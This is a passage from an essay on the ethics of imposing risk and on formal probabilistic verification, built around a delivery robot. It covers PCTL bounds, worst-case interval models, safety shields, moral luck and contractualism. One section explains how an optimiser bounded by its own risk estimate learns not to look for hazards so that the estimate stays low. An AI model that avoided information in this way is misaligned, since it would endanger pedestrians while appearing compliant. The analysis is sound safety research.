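Burri thinks there is a problem even when everyone agrees on the right class. In her example, the owner of a pit bull called Faustus wants to know what risk an hour's walk imposes on other people. The national statistics on dog-related accidents include those at home and at the vet. The owner divides the annual total by a rough estimate of all the hours people spend walking dogs and gets 0.00000137 per hour.

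Faustus is not an average dog, however. His breed and the crowded city he lives in raise the risk, while his good temper, his leash and his owner's experience lower it. The owner could look for studies of all five factors, but would then have to do the same for every other risky activity and keep up with new research. Alternatively, the owner could guess, multiplying by 10 for the breed and by 2 for the city, then dividing by 5 for experience, by 2 for temper and by 2 for the leash. Burri's multipliers cancel out exactly:

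(10 × 2) / (5 × 2 × 2) = 1

These adjustments bring the estimate back to 0.00000137. If solid evidence showed the breed raises the risk a thousandfold rather than tenfold, the result would be a hundred times higher. Guessing also invites wishful thinking, since many owners are convinced their own dog would never attack anyone. The owner could use the national figure unadjusted, but it describes the average walk rather than this particular one.

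Burri also considers an ideal reasoner, because a defender of numerical principles might reply that the right answer exists even if ordinary people can't work it out. Her ideal reasoner finds fairly reliable data on dog accidents in general, a rough indication of the effect of breed, and nothing on the rest. The reasoner considers more factors relevant than anyone can quantify. Burri expects this gap to be normal, because good data are expensive and few people have tested the effect of a leash. A conscientious reasoner would then decline to name a probability, or even a narrow range.

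Burri cites the philosopher Hugh Mellor's remark that betting odds measure a person's degree of belief only if the person already has one, so making the careful reasoner bet would produce a number but not necessarily a degree of belief. If the reasoner has none, the probability is indeterminate on Burri's definition, and so is the permissibility of the walk under any principle that depends on that probability. Burri finds it implausible that it should so often be indeterminate whether someone may walk a dog. Letting the ideal reasoner do the missing studies would remove much of the indeterminacy, but it would also hold ordinary people to evidence far beyond their reach.

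Burri concludes that principles of permissible risk imposition should not refer to quantified individual risks, though she allows that a case can sometimes be decided using a number. Lisa, an experienced handler, walks a friendly Labrador in the countryside and always keeps it on a leash. Every relevant factor makes her safer than average, so the national average is an upper bound on her risk. If the average is acceptable, so is her walk. For Faustus, some factors raise the risk and others lower it, so the average is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

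Burri proposes rules of due care, such as leash laws, in place of individual risks. Statistics for the whole society have to support the claims that the total risk is low enough if people generally follow the rules, and that no other workable set of rules would keep it similarly low with less restriction. Individuals then follow the rules, with exceptions based on each rule's purpose. For example, a retired police dog handler may skip a compulsory beginners' course, while an inexperienced owner whose aggressive dog could easily overpower him should not rely on a leash.

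Under Burri's proposal, an engineer could still check a set of driving rules ("walking pace within two metres of a person", "stop if a van blocks the view") against a PCTL bound, using average figures for all footpaths. On the street, the robot would follow the rules without calculating any probability of injury. It would need some way to recognise exceptions, such as when ice makes walking pace too fast, and the PCTL formula doesn't contain the purpose of a rule. Burri also limits her proposal to activities that already have defensible laws and customs, which delivery robots may be too new to have.

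Her objection about burdens is much weaker against a manufacturer than against a dog owner. A company that sends out thousands of robots can pay for studies, so the effort of research seems a poor reason to excuse it. On unfamiliar streets, some relevant factors will still be impossible to measure, but Lisa's case suggests a way to handle this, because an upper limit on Lisa's risk was enough without knowing the exact value.

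### Checking the worst model in a set

In formal verification, an interval Markov chain gives each step a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of an exact value, so it represents a set of ordinary chains. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties*, count a formula as true of the set if it is true of every chain in it.

Suppose the engineer can establish only that the slow crossing's probability of injury lies between 0.0002 and 0.004. Neither `P≤0.001 [F injury]` nor its negation, `P>0.001 [F injury]`, holds for every chain in this set, because one chain has a probability of 0.004 and another has 0.0002. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the robot meets the bound. The MDP produced a similar result earlier, but there the robot could choose its policy, whereas here nobody can choose which chain is the real one.

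A cautious engineer treats the undecided case as a failure and checks the bound against the worst model in the set. Researchers describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called "nature", who picks the probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, set out how to compute nature's best move. Suppose the slow crossing can end in three ways:

| Next state | Interval | Probability of injury from there |
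|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.0002 to 0.004 | 1 |
| Stuck halfway | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Delivered | 0.7 to 0.95 | 0 |

1. Give every state its lower limit. These add up to 0.7502, which leaves 0.2498 to distribute.
2. Raise the worst state, "injury", to its upper limit of 0.004. This uses 0.0038.
3. Raise the next worst, "stuck halfway", to 0.2. This uses 0.15.
4. Give the remaining 0.096 to "delivered", which ends up with 0.796.

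The worst-case probability of injury is 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0042. In a larger model, the program repeats this calculation for every state and action until the values converge.

Puggelli, Li and colleagues proved in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* that worst-case checking is feasible for large models, with a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model if the formula has no step limits. Their case studies also showed that small uncertainties can change the results considerably. In one, four computers flip coins to reach agreement. With fair coins, the minimum probability of a particular agreement rises towards 0.5 as the designer lets the process run longer. If one computer's coin may land heads with any probability from 0.495 to 0.505, that minimum soon starts to fall instead. In another, a new device must find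 a free network address before a deadline, and realistic uncertainty raised the worst-case probability of failure to as much as 15 times the ordinary estimate. A robot that passes at 0.0005 on exact figures could easily fail after a correction of that size.

*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses interval models as finite approximations of machines that move continuously. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends worst-case checking to interval models in which several agents act at once.

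### From "whose model?" to "which set?"

Intervals still leave the question of whose probabilities to use, because somebody has to choose the set. If the designer leaves out the school data, the interval might shrink to 0.0002–0.0009, and the slow crossing passes. If a cautious regulator admits every possible probability, the interval is 0–1, and the crossing can't be guaranteed to meet any threshold below 1. The candidates for setting the limits are again the robot's beliefs, the designer's model and the careful engineer's judgement.

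The set also has to specify which probabilities occur together. Suppose that on dry days someone steps in front of the robot on 4% of crossings, and the brakes fail to prevent an injury in 2% of those cases. On wet days, when fewer people are about, the figures are 1% and 8%. The probability of injury is 0.0008 in either weather, so the robot meets the bound of 0.001. If the engineer instead uses two separate intervals, 1–4% and 2–8%, the model also allows the crowds of a dry day to be combined with the brakes of a wet one. The worst case is then 0.0032, which exceeds the bound even though that combination never occurs.

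*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) presents a method that reduces this kind of excess caution when several probabilities depend on the same unknown quantities, such as the reliability of two radio channels to a Mars rover. The method discards combinations of probabilities that no single set of values for those quantities could produce. In the paper's tests, the resulting limits were much tighter than separate intervals from the same data. Sometimes no set of values fits all the data. This is unlikely if the assumed structure is correct, so it is evidence that the structure is wrong. An engineer who wrongly assumed that one figure for brake reliability held at both the school and the park could discover the mistake this way.

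A further choice is whether nature picks the probabilities once or again at every step. An unknown defect in the brakes suits the first reading, and changing weather suits the second. For the robot's simple bound the worst case is the same, but Sen and colleagues show that the readings can disagree when a formula contains two or more P operators. Suppose a gust pushes the robot left with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and otherwise right. Consider

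`P≥0.5 [X left] ∨ P≥0.5 [X right]`

If nature chooses only once, the formula is true because one side has a probability of at least 0.5 in every chain. If nature can choose again, the formula is false because each half must hold for every possible choice, and neither does.

All of this concerns uncertainty about facts. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, Van de Poel (2025) distinguishes this from uncertainty about which moral theory of acceptable risk is right. Wider intervals make the robot more cautious about brakes and children, but they don't help an engineer who doubts that 0.001 is the right threshold.

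### The advantage of not looking

A bound on the agent's own beliefs has a worse defect than inaccuracy, because it can make ignorance profitable. Leave the fast crossing aside, and suppose a van is parked at the kerb. On 10% of trips a child is standing behind it, and the slow crossing then has a 0.0041 probability of injury. On the other 90% the probability is 0.0001. A robot that doesn't check has an estimate of

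0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0041 = 0.0005,

which satisfies the bound, so it crosses every time and takes 12 minutes. A robot that checks behind the van finds a child on one trip in ten. Its estimate then jumps to 0.0041, and it has to take the 30-minute detour. Its average time is 13.8 minutes, and its average probability of injury is only 0.0001. Checking makes the pedestrians five times safer, but an optimiser that minimises time under a bound on its current estimate will learn not to check. (If a clear view also allowed the robot to cross fast, it would have a reason to look, but only to save time.)

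Designers have the same incentive when they choose sensors and test sites. The "should have known" standard removes that incentive by using the estimate that a reasonable check would have produced. In one of Simons's examples, someone digs a ditch around a person he hasn't noticed, who now has an 80% chance of falling in. Based on the digger's beliefs, the risk to that person is practically zero. On Oberdiek's view, the digger had a duty to investigate first, and he would have found the person if he had.

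Worst-case checking also discourages ignorance. If the robot treats "child" and "no child" as two possible models, the worse one gives 0.0041, and the robot may not cross until it has looked. Schnitzer and colleagues assign the interval 0–1 to any action that nobody has tried, so an untested manoeuvre fails every useful safety bound. This works only if the data determine the set of models, because a designer who can choose the set freely can leave out the model with the child.

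Neither approach determines how much the robot should check before it crosses. With the earlier weight of 1,000,000 per injury, checking behind the van prevents 400 in expected harm. The check takes 1.8 minutes, a delay that counts as a loss of 4.5 on a lunch trip. When the robot is carrying blood, the same check would be pointless if the robot should cross whatever it finds. Avoiding the extra risk to the child is worth 4,000, while the detour would do 90,000 in harm to the patient.

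### Three million clean trips

Many learned agents have no explicit model of states and probabilities. For example, a neural network may map camera images to steering commands, and nobody can read the probability of injury off its weights. An engineer can still estimate that probability by running the agent many times and counting how often injuries occur.

Suppose n independent trials produce no injury. If the true probability per trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

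(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any larger p would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. A bound of 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. At 12 minutes a trip, three million trips would occupy one robot day and night for 68 years, or a thousand robots for 25 days. A single injury raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the total would have to grow to 4.7 million trips with no second injury.

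Even a robot that meets the 0.001 bound can easily fail the test. If the slow crossing has a true injury probability of 0.0005, the robot has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trips without an injury. Those trips would injure 1.5 people on average, which is a good reason to use simulations or test dummies. A large model needs still more data. Schnitzer and colleagues divide the permitted error among all the unknown probabilities. With 1,000 of them and 95% confidence overall, each upper limit rises from 3/n to about 10/n. The engineer also has to choose the confidence level, which is a second threshold alongside 0.001 and isn't part of the norm against unreasonable risk.

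However many trials pass without an injury, the interval for its probability still runs from zero to some small positive number, so trials can't establish whether injury is possible at all. This doesn't affect a plain bound on the probability of reaching "injury", but it can affect more complicated formulas, because an interval that includes zero allows the transition to a state to be absent. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that standard methods carry over when every interval either excludes zero or consists of zero alone. Engineers often meet this condition by deciding in advance which transitions exist, based on their knowledge of the machine rather than on the trials.

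The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble deployment. Suppose the test site has no parked vans, but on one real trip in a thousand a child runs out from behind one, and the robot hits the child half the time. The real probability of injury is then at least 0.0005 per trip. Three million clean trials at the test site would put it at no more than one in a million, which is too low by a factor of at least 500. More trials at the same site would only make the wrong figure look more certain. Retraining raises a similar doubt, because the new policy may behave differently in the situations that matter. The old trials count as evidence about the new policy only if the engineer has grounds to think it behaves the same way in those situations.

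## Judging a choice before the act and after the outcome

An accident investigator usually has evidence from only one trip. Suppose the robot crossed slowly and broke a pedestrian's ankle. `P≤0.001 [F injury]` was true when the robot left the kerb, and the accident doesn't change that, because the formula describes the starting state and every future that was possible from there. If the robot had crossed fast and hit nobody, it would still have exceeded the bound. The norm against unreasonable risk has to guide choices beforehand, but people also invoke it afterwards, when they know what happened.

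### What a single trip can prove

A single trip with an injury refutes `G ¬injury`, the claim that no injury ever occurs. Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues (2013) explain in *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* that refuting a bound on an event's probability requires a set of runs that all lead to the event and whose total probability exceeds the bound.

If the engineer knows the model, this set can be small. The path from the kerb to an injury on the fast crossing has a probability of 0.002, so it refutes the bound of 0.001 by itself. If the robot keeps crossing slowly, its total probability of injury exceeds 0.001 only on the third trip, so the set needs three paths, one for a first injury on each trip. With a threshold of 0.5, the smallest set contains 1,386 paths. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) points out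 that for some violations no finite set is enough. For example, a robot that crosses slowly forever violates `P<1 [F injury]`, but any finite set of its paths to injury has a total probability below 1.

The engineer reads the probabilities of these paths off the model, so none of the paths has to occur. Observing a trip does not reveal its probability. Suppose a trip ends in an injury. A Markov chain could give the trip's first step a probability of 0.0001 and otherwise send the robot straight to a safe final state. This chain could have produced the whole trip, yet it satisfies the bound. The same construction works for any threshold above zero, so no single trip can prove a breach of a bound strictly between 0 and 1. A threshold of zero is different, because one injury shows that the probability was not zero. A trip without an injury does not prove that the robot complied.

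This limits what a monitor can conclude while the robot is running. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) presents monitors that observe one run of an unknown Markov chain and give a true-or-false verdict with a level of confidence. They need only the states visited so far and a lower bound on the chain's transition probabilities. The bound helps because a robot that has gone round the same loop hundreds of times would probably have found any exit by now. If an exit has a probability of at least 0.01 per round, the chance of missing it 300 times in a row is at most about 5%. But the verdict is about whether this run satisfies a property such as "no injury ever occurs", not whether the probability of injury was below 0.001 at the kerb.

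An outcome can still be evidence of how the robot acted. Suppose an investigator considers it equally likely that the robot crossed fast or slowly. An injury is four times as probable on a fast crossing, so after an accident the probability that the robot crossed fast rises from 0.5 to 0.8. After a crossing without an accident, it hardly changes. So it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a robot that has hurt someone, but only while its conduct is in doubt. Once the logs show a slow crossing, the injury is no longer a reason to think the robot broke the bound.

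### Acceptable from the kerb, reckless in the crowd

Even without hindsight, whether a policy meets a risk threshold can depend on when it is evaluated. Suppose the robot meets a dense crowd on 1% of its trips and endangers nobody on the others. Its policy in a crowd is to drive on, with a 0.05 probability of injuring someone, although stopping would have no downside. Evaluated from the kerb, the probability of injury is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which is within the threshold. At the crowd it is 0.05, fifty times the threshold. Driving on is indefensible even though the robot rarely meets crowds, and it fails the negligence standard because the robot could simply stop.

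Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found the same behaviour in agents with a limit on expected cost. In their example, a rover can drive through cave tunnel A or tunnel B, and its expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel B has no rocks. Tunnel A offers a higher reward, but with probability 0.5 it has rocks that would damage the rover's wheels at a cost of 10. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so the expected cost of entering tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it doesn't. The average is exactly 5, so the best policy within the limit is to enter tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". In half of all runs, the rover enters tunnel A after its sensor has reported rocks, when the expected cost is above the limit and tunnel B is safe.

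Excluding randomised policies doesn't help here, because the rover and the robot always take the same action in the same situation. The randomness comes from the rocks and the crowds, and good luck on most trips offsets recklessness on a few.

The obvious remedy is to require the bound in every state the robot can reach:

`P≥1 [G P≤0.001 [F injury]]`

This turns out to be far too strict. In the injury state itself, the probability of "ever reaching injury" is 1, so the inner bound is false there, and the formula fails if an injury is possible at all. Exempting that state gives

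`P≥1 [G (injury ∨ P≤0.001 [F injury])]`

which correctly condemns driving into the crowd. But it also condemns robots that have merely been unlucky. Suppose the brakes fail on one slow crossing in a thousand, and the robot can then steer into a hedge, with a 0.5 probability of injuring someone, or carry on, with a probability of 0.9. A robot that always steers into the hedge has a total probability of 0.0005 from the kerb. It has done the best it could at every point, yet it breaks the every-state bound as soon as the brakes fail. To comply, it would have to avoid every crossing on which they might.

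The exempted formula tolerates only injuries that come without warning, because the probability of injury has to jump from at most 0.001 to 1 in a single step. If the model's states record what the robot can perceive, better sensors can make a robot violate the formula. A robot that detects a collision half a second ahead passes through a state with a high probability of injury, while a robot that doesn't detect it never enters such a state before the injury.

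Ho and colleagues impose a similar requirement on costs. At every point, the cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the original limit. Their algorithm found policies without violations on all their test problems, though sometimes with considerably lower reward. In a larger version of the cave, it earned a reward of 1.03 and never broke the limit, while a standard method earned 1.61 but broke the limit in 50% of runs.

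A shield, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, can make allowance for bad luck. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still states its safety requirement as a bound on the whole policy from the start, which leaves room for the robot in the crowd. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead apply a test in each state:

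1. Allow every action after which the agent could still stay safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ.
2. If no action passes, allow those whose probability of staying safe is within κ of the safest action's.

With θ = 0.001 and κ = 0.1, the shield stops the robot at the crowd. When the brakes fail, neither option reaches 0.999, so the shield allows only the hedge.

This is closer to how people judge a driver in an emergency, but the shield keeps no record of risks already taken, so small permitted risks can still add up. It also treats every emergency alike, regardless of its cause. If the operator had skipped a brake inspection, the trip might be negligent even if the swerve into the hedge was faultless, and only an evaluation at an earlier moment would show that.

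### Facts or evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether obligations depend on the facts or on the evidence. On what Michael Zimmerman calls the Objective View, people ought to do whatever is actually best. On the Subjective View, they ought to do whatever they believe is best. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2008), Zimmerman defends the Prospective View, on which people ought to choose the option with the greatest expectable value, roughly the expected value given the evidence available to them. Holly Smith sets out his main argument and rejects it in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011).

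The argument rests on a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint.

| Option | Possible results on Jill's evidence | Expectable value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | partial cure | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | complete cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | permanent illness | 0 | 0 |

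Drug A is actually best, so on the Objective View Jill ought to prescribe it. But she cannot tell A from C, and any conscientious doctor would prescribe B. Jill knows that B isn't the best option, because either A or C must be better. Zimmerman holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Since a conscientious doctor would prescribe B, prescribing B can't be wrong, and the Objective View must be false.

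Holly Smith's more serious objection is that the same argument defeats the Prospective View. In her example, Harry, another doctor, is treating Renee's tremor and can't estimate any probabilities. He can do nothing, with a worst possible result of −30, or give one of two treatments, whose worst results are −110 and −160 and involve losing the use of a hand. A reliable senior colleague tells him that doing nothing does not maximise expectable value. Smith thinks a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, to avoid the terrible outcomes, although he knows this is wrong on the Prospective View. By Zimmerman's reasoning, people should then adopt a rule to minimise the worst possible loss, and a case with even less information would defeat that rule too. Smith concludes that the argument can't establish any account of obligation.

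Harry's case is less convincing than Jill's. On the figures Smith suggests for the colleague's evidence, Renee has a 90% chance of losing the use of her foot if she is left untreated, while one treatment carries only a 1% chance that she will lose the use of a hand. Harry doesn't know these figures, but the colleague's remark is a good reason to ask for them before leaving Renee untreated. Smith's other objection is harder to answer. Zimmerman allows a conscientious person to take a 0.99998 chance of acting wrongly, but not to do what she believes is wrong, and it is hard to see why so small a difference should matter so much.

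The Prospective View nevertheless describes the guidance a robot needs. A rule to stop on exactly those trips that would otherwise end in an injury would be perfect, but the robot couldn't follow it because it can't know in advance which trips those are. A PCTL bound can use probabilities based on the available evidence, but it captures only part of the view. A bound of 0.001 on the probability of the patient's death correctly forbids drugs A and C, but it also allows Jill to give no drug.

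### The driver who hit someone

In papers from 1976, both called *Moral Luck*, Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams asked whether outcomes can affect a person's moral standing. Suppose two drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement in the same way. One finds it empty and the other kills a pedestrian. Both took the same risk, but most people blame the second driver far more. Nagel thought this reaction conflicted with the plausible principle that people are responsible only for what they control, since neither driver controlled whether anyone was on the pavement.

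Williams considered a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel. If he said that he had taken every precaution and then thought no more about it, he would seem to be missing something. This is the best case for letting outcomes matter, and it does not depend on a mistake about the risk. But it concerns how someone should respond to having caused harm. The driver may owe the family a visit, an apology or help, and none of this shows that he ought to have driven differently. Similarly, a pedestrian's injury can give the robot's operator new duties, even if the robot satisfied every reasonable bound.

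### How outcomes change estimates of earlier risk

The greater blame for the drunk driver who kills may partly be a mistake caused by hindsight. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), using a city's decision whether to take precautions against a flood. One group read evidence presented at an administrative hearing before any flood, and another read parallel material presented at a trial after a flood had damaged a property. In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precautions. In the second, 57% found the city negligent for not taking them, and participants also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. A third group received a procedure meant to counteract hindsight, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the second.

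The groups differed in more than their knowledge of the flood. Only the trial had an injured owner asking for money, and the verdicts didn't match exactly, since "negligent" is not quite the opposite of "justified". The higher probability estimates are therefore more informative, because both groups were estimating the same thing from parallel evidence.

In the five studies reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey left their undergraduate participants little doubt about the probabilities. In the first study, 20 participants rated medical decisions. In one case, a physician decided to relieve a 55-year-old man's heart condition with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients, and participants learned whether the man survived. Across the studies, participants rated the same kind of decision more favourably when it turned out well, even though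 they knew everything relevant that the decision-makers had known. Most of those asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

Later work confirms the effect and helps explain it. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment with 692 people online and found a larger effect than the original study had. In *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2023), Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 participants. A harmful outcome made people think the harm had been more probable, and they then attributed more negligence and blame. Some of Kneer and Skoczeń's methods for reducing the bias worked.

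Kneer and Edouard Machery had already found in *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019) that when the same people judged a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, the vast majority considered them equally blameworthy, though the outcome had more effect on their judgements about punishment. When separate groups each judged one agent, the outcome affected every kind of judgement. This suggests that much of the extra blame for unlucky agents comes from a distorted estimate of the risk rather than from a considered belief in moral luck.

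An advantage of a bound is that an engineer can record the model, the threshold and the result of the check before the robot sets out, so nobody has to reconstruct the probability after an accident. An investigator can then compare the estimate with the evidence available at the time, though the record alone can't show that the estimate was reasonable.

### Who may complain, and when?

Contractualists in moral philosophy ask whether people can justify an act to everyone it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on the basis of their own burdens, so many people's small complaints never add up to a large one. For risky acts, the result depends on whether people make their complaints before the act or after the outcome. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) compares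 the two approaches.

Ex ante contractualists judge a choice by each person's prospects before the act, and discount a possible harm by its improbability. Their best case is Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive the same vaccine. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 1-in-1,000 chance of death and does no other harm. Every child has better prospects with Vaccine 2, so nobody can reasonably object to it in advance. Ex post contractualists assess complaints after the outcome is known. About a thousand children will have died under Vaccine 2, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so this view requires Vaccine 1, which hardly any parent would choose.

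The best case for the ex post view involves an unexploded mine. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field, and one of them will certainly set it off. You could clear the mine, but going out in bad weather would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Each labourer has only a 1% chance of being injured, so once the harm is discounted by its probability, each labourer's complaint is a tenth as strong as yours. On the ex ante view, you may therefore leave the mine uncleared. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau objects that somebody is certain to be hurt, and that not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount that person's complaint.

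Ex ante contractualism also seems to permit a rule that selects a few people at random for painful medical experiments against their will, because the rule might improve everyone's prospects. Frick replies with a decomposition test, under which people must be able to justify each voluntary act at the time they perform it. The experiment fails this test because nobody could justify it to a subject already strapped to the table. The robot in the crowd fails for the same reason, since a policy that looked acceptable at the kerb includes an act that nobody could justify to the people in front of the robot.

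Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. After the event, people may complain about both the harm they suffered and the risk they faced. If Jones plays Russian roulette on somebody and the gun doesn't fire, the victim can still complain about the risk. With Vaccine 1, a child can object to the paralysis and to having faced a certainty of it. With Vaccine 2, a child who dies can object to the death and to having faced a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. If complaints about risk are weighty enough, the child given Vaccine 1 has the stronger combined complaint, so Vaccine 2 should be chosen.

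He also applies his view to the case of Gareth, a trapped miner. The same money could either rescue Gareth or cut the other miners' risk of death from 3% to 1%. With 100 other miners, prevention would save two lives on average, and with a million it would save 20,000.

| Case | Ex ante view | Ex post view | Suikkanen's combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 |
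| Gareth and 100 others | Rescue | Prevention | Rescue |
| Gareth and a million others | Rescue | Prevention | Prevention |

The combined view gives the verdicts that Frick and Suikkanen find intuitive, but it does so too easily. Suikkanen says that some version of it will match whatever the right principles turn out to be, because its defenders can choose how much weight to give complaints about risk. Setting a separate threshold for every act had the same weakness. In the vaccine case, the view also seems to count the paralysis twice, once as a harm and once as a certain "risk" of that harm.

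James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the choice between ex ante and ex post complaints as a dilemma. Ex post complaints make most public policy hard to justify, while ex ante contractualism is hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of permitted risks should receive compensation. A defender could reply that people would want compensation arranged in advance, just as they buy insurance. But the payment would then depend on what the scheme is worth to everyone beforehand, whereas an injured pedestrian's claim seems to rest on the injury.

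### Defending the choice from every possible future

In Sven Ove Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, a person judges a choice before acting by imagining looking back from the end of each important possible future. They ask whether they could defend the choice, given what they knew when they made it. In his example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. They could defend tossing the coin even if they lost, because an even chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple, but they couldn't explain why they took the apple instead. Hansson calls being unable to defend a choice in this way negative retrospection rather than regret, since people often regret sensible choices.

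Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned this into a program. A designer supplies the actions, their possible outcomes and the moral principles, and the program then works as follows:

1. For each outcome, generate the argument that the action was acceptable even though it led there.
2. Let an outcome of another action attack this argument if it avoided a violation that occurred here, and if that other action was also less likely to violate the principle.
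3. Choose the action whose unattacked outcomes have the highest total probability.

The test case is a library system. A student is revising at the last minute, and the system can identify from other students' loans which book would help. If the system recommends the book, the student has a 0.6 chance of using it. The student's chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it. Recommending the book also carries a 0.05 chance that the other students find out their data was used. When only passing matters, the system recommends the book, which raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54. If passing is worth 1 and discovery is worth −5, the expected value of recommending the book falls to 0.29, just below the 0.3 for not recommending it, so the system does not recommend the book.

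It also stays silent if passing is worth 1 and a separate rule forbids misusing data. Every outcome of the recommendation then breaks the rule, so the recommendation has no chance of being free from attack. Staying silent is open to attack only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so it has a 0.3 chance of being free from attack.

Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the procedure from single actions to whole policies. They give each policy a non-acceptability score, which they describe as its probability of reaching an outcome with negative retrospection, added up over the moral theories. The planner chooses a policy with the lowest score. (Their formula actually counts every attacking argument, so dividing one outcome into two could change the score.)

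In the main example, Hal has lost his insulin and may die before new supplies arrive. He could steal some from his neighbour Carla, who might then die. When both lives have equal priority, the planner has Hal steal the insulin, with a score of 0.109. The score isn't zero because he may steal it and die anyway. Adding an equally ranked rule against stealing raises the score to 0.237, but Hal still steals. If the rule instead permits stealing with compensation, he leaves as much money as he can, and the score falls to 0.147. When Carla's life has priority over his, he stays at home. The model had only 286 combinations of state and time. The researchers recommend the method for small problems because the number of histories to compare can grow exponentially.

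Hypothetical retrospection compares the available choices, whereas a bound tests each one separately. If the principle is "cause no injury", the robot that drives into the crowd cannot defend an injury, because stopping would have been safer. Its policy scores 0.0005 when evaluated from the kerb, while the policy of stopping scores zero. Hypothetical retrospection therefore rejects driving on, even though both policies satisfy the bound. It accepts the swerve into the hedge when the brakes fail, because the only alternative was worse.

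The procedure needs no threshold, but the designer has to choose and rank the principles, and the ranking can matter more than any threshold did. Suppose the robot is carrying lunch and can cross fast or take the detour. If the designer ranks "cause no injury" and "do not be late" equally, the detour scores 1 because it is always late. The fast crossing scores only 0.002 because it can't be defended if it injures someone, so the program crosses fast. The score reflects how often a choice violates a principle but not how serious the violation is. If the designer ranks injury above lateness, the program takes the detour, as a lexicographic rule would. The designer could instead combine injuries and delay into a single utility measure. Then, unless there is a tie, only the option with the highest expected utility is free from attack, so the procedure gives the same answer as calculating expected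 costs for lunch and blood.

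## Formulas that go beyond a fixed bound

Hypothetical retrospection drops both the formula and the threshold. A defender of the reduction could instead keep the formula and extend it. The smallest change is to let the threshold vary between errands.

### A number for each errand

No single threshold suits both the lunch and the blood delivery, but each errand can have its own. For example, a threshold of 0.0003 for lunch allows only the detour, while 0.002 for blood allows the fast crossing. An engineer could store these thresholds in a table for the robot to check before each trip.

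Such a number exists exactly when every permissible option carries less risk than every forbidden one. Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel for which each minute of delay costs 100, while an injury still costs 1,000,000. The slow crossing has an expected cost of 1,700, against 3,000 for the fast crossing and 3,100 for the detour, so it is the reasonable choice. Now suppose the robot could also dawdle on the footpath, taking 30 minutes with the same 0.0005 probability of injury as the slow crossing. Dawdling is negligent because the detour takes just as long and has a fifth of the risk, but any threshold that allows the slow crossing also allows dawdling.

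A threshold also fails when the option that is safer for pedestrians is the wrong one. Taking the detour with blood on board endangers pedestrians least, but the patient may bleed to death in the meantime. No upper bound on injuries to pedestrians can forbid the detour while allowing the fast crossing. The engineer would also need to bound the probability that the patient dies.

Even a table that matches every verdict doesn't explain them. The engineer chose 0.002 for blood because weighing the patient's loss against the danger to pedestrians had already shown that the fast crossing was right. Suppose the city opens a gate that shortens the detour to 14 minutes. For the parcel, the detour's total cost falls to 1,500, so the slow crossing is no longer reasonable. But the crossing's probability of injury is still 0.0005, so the table still allows it. Someone who knew only the table would see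 no reason to revise it.

### Rules, standards and directives

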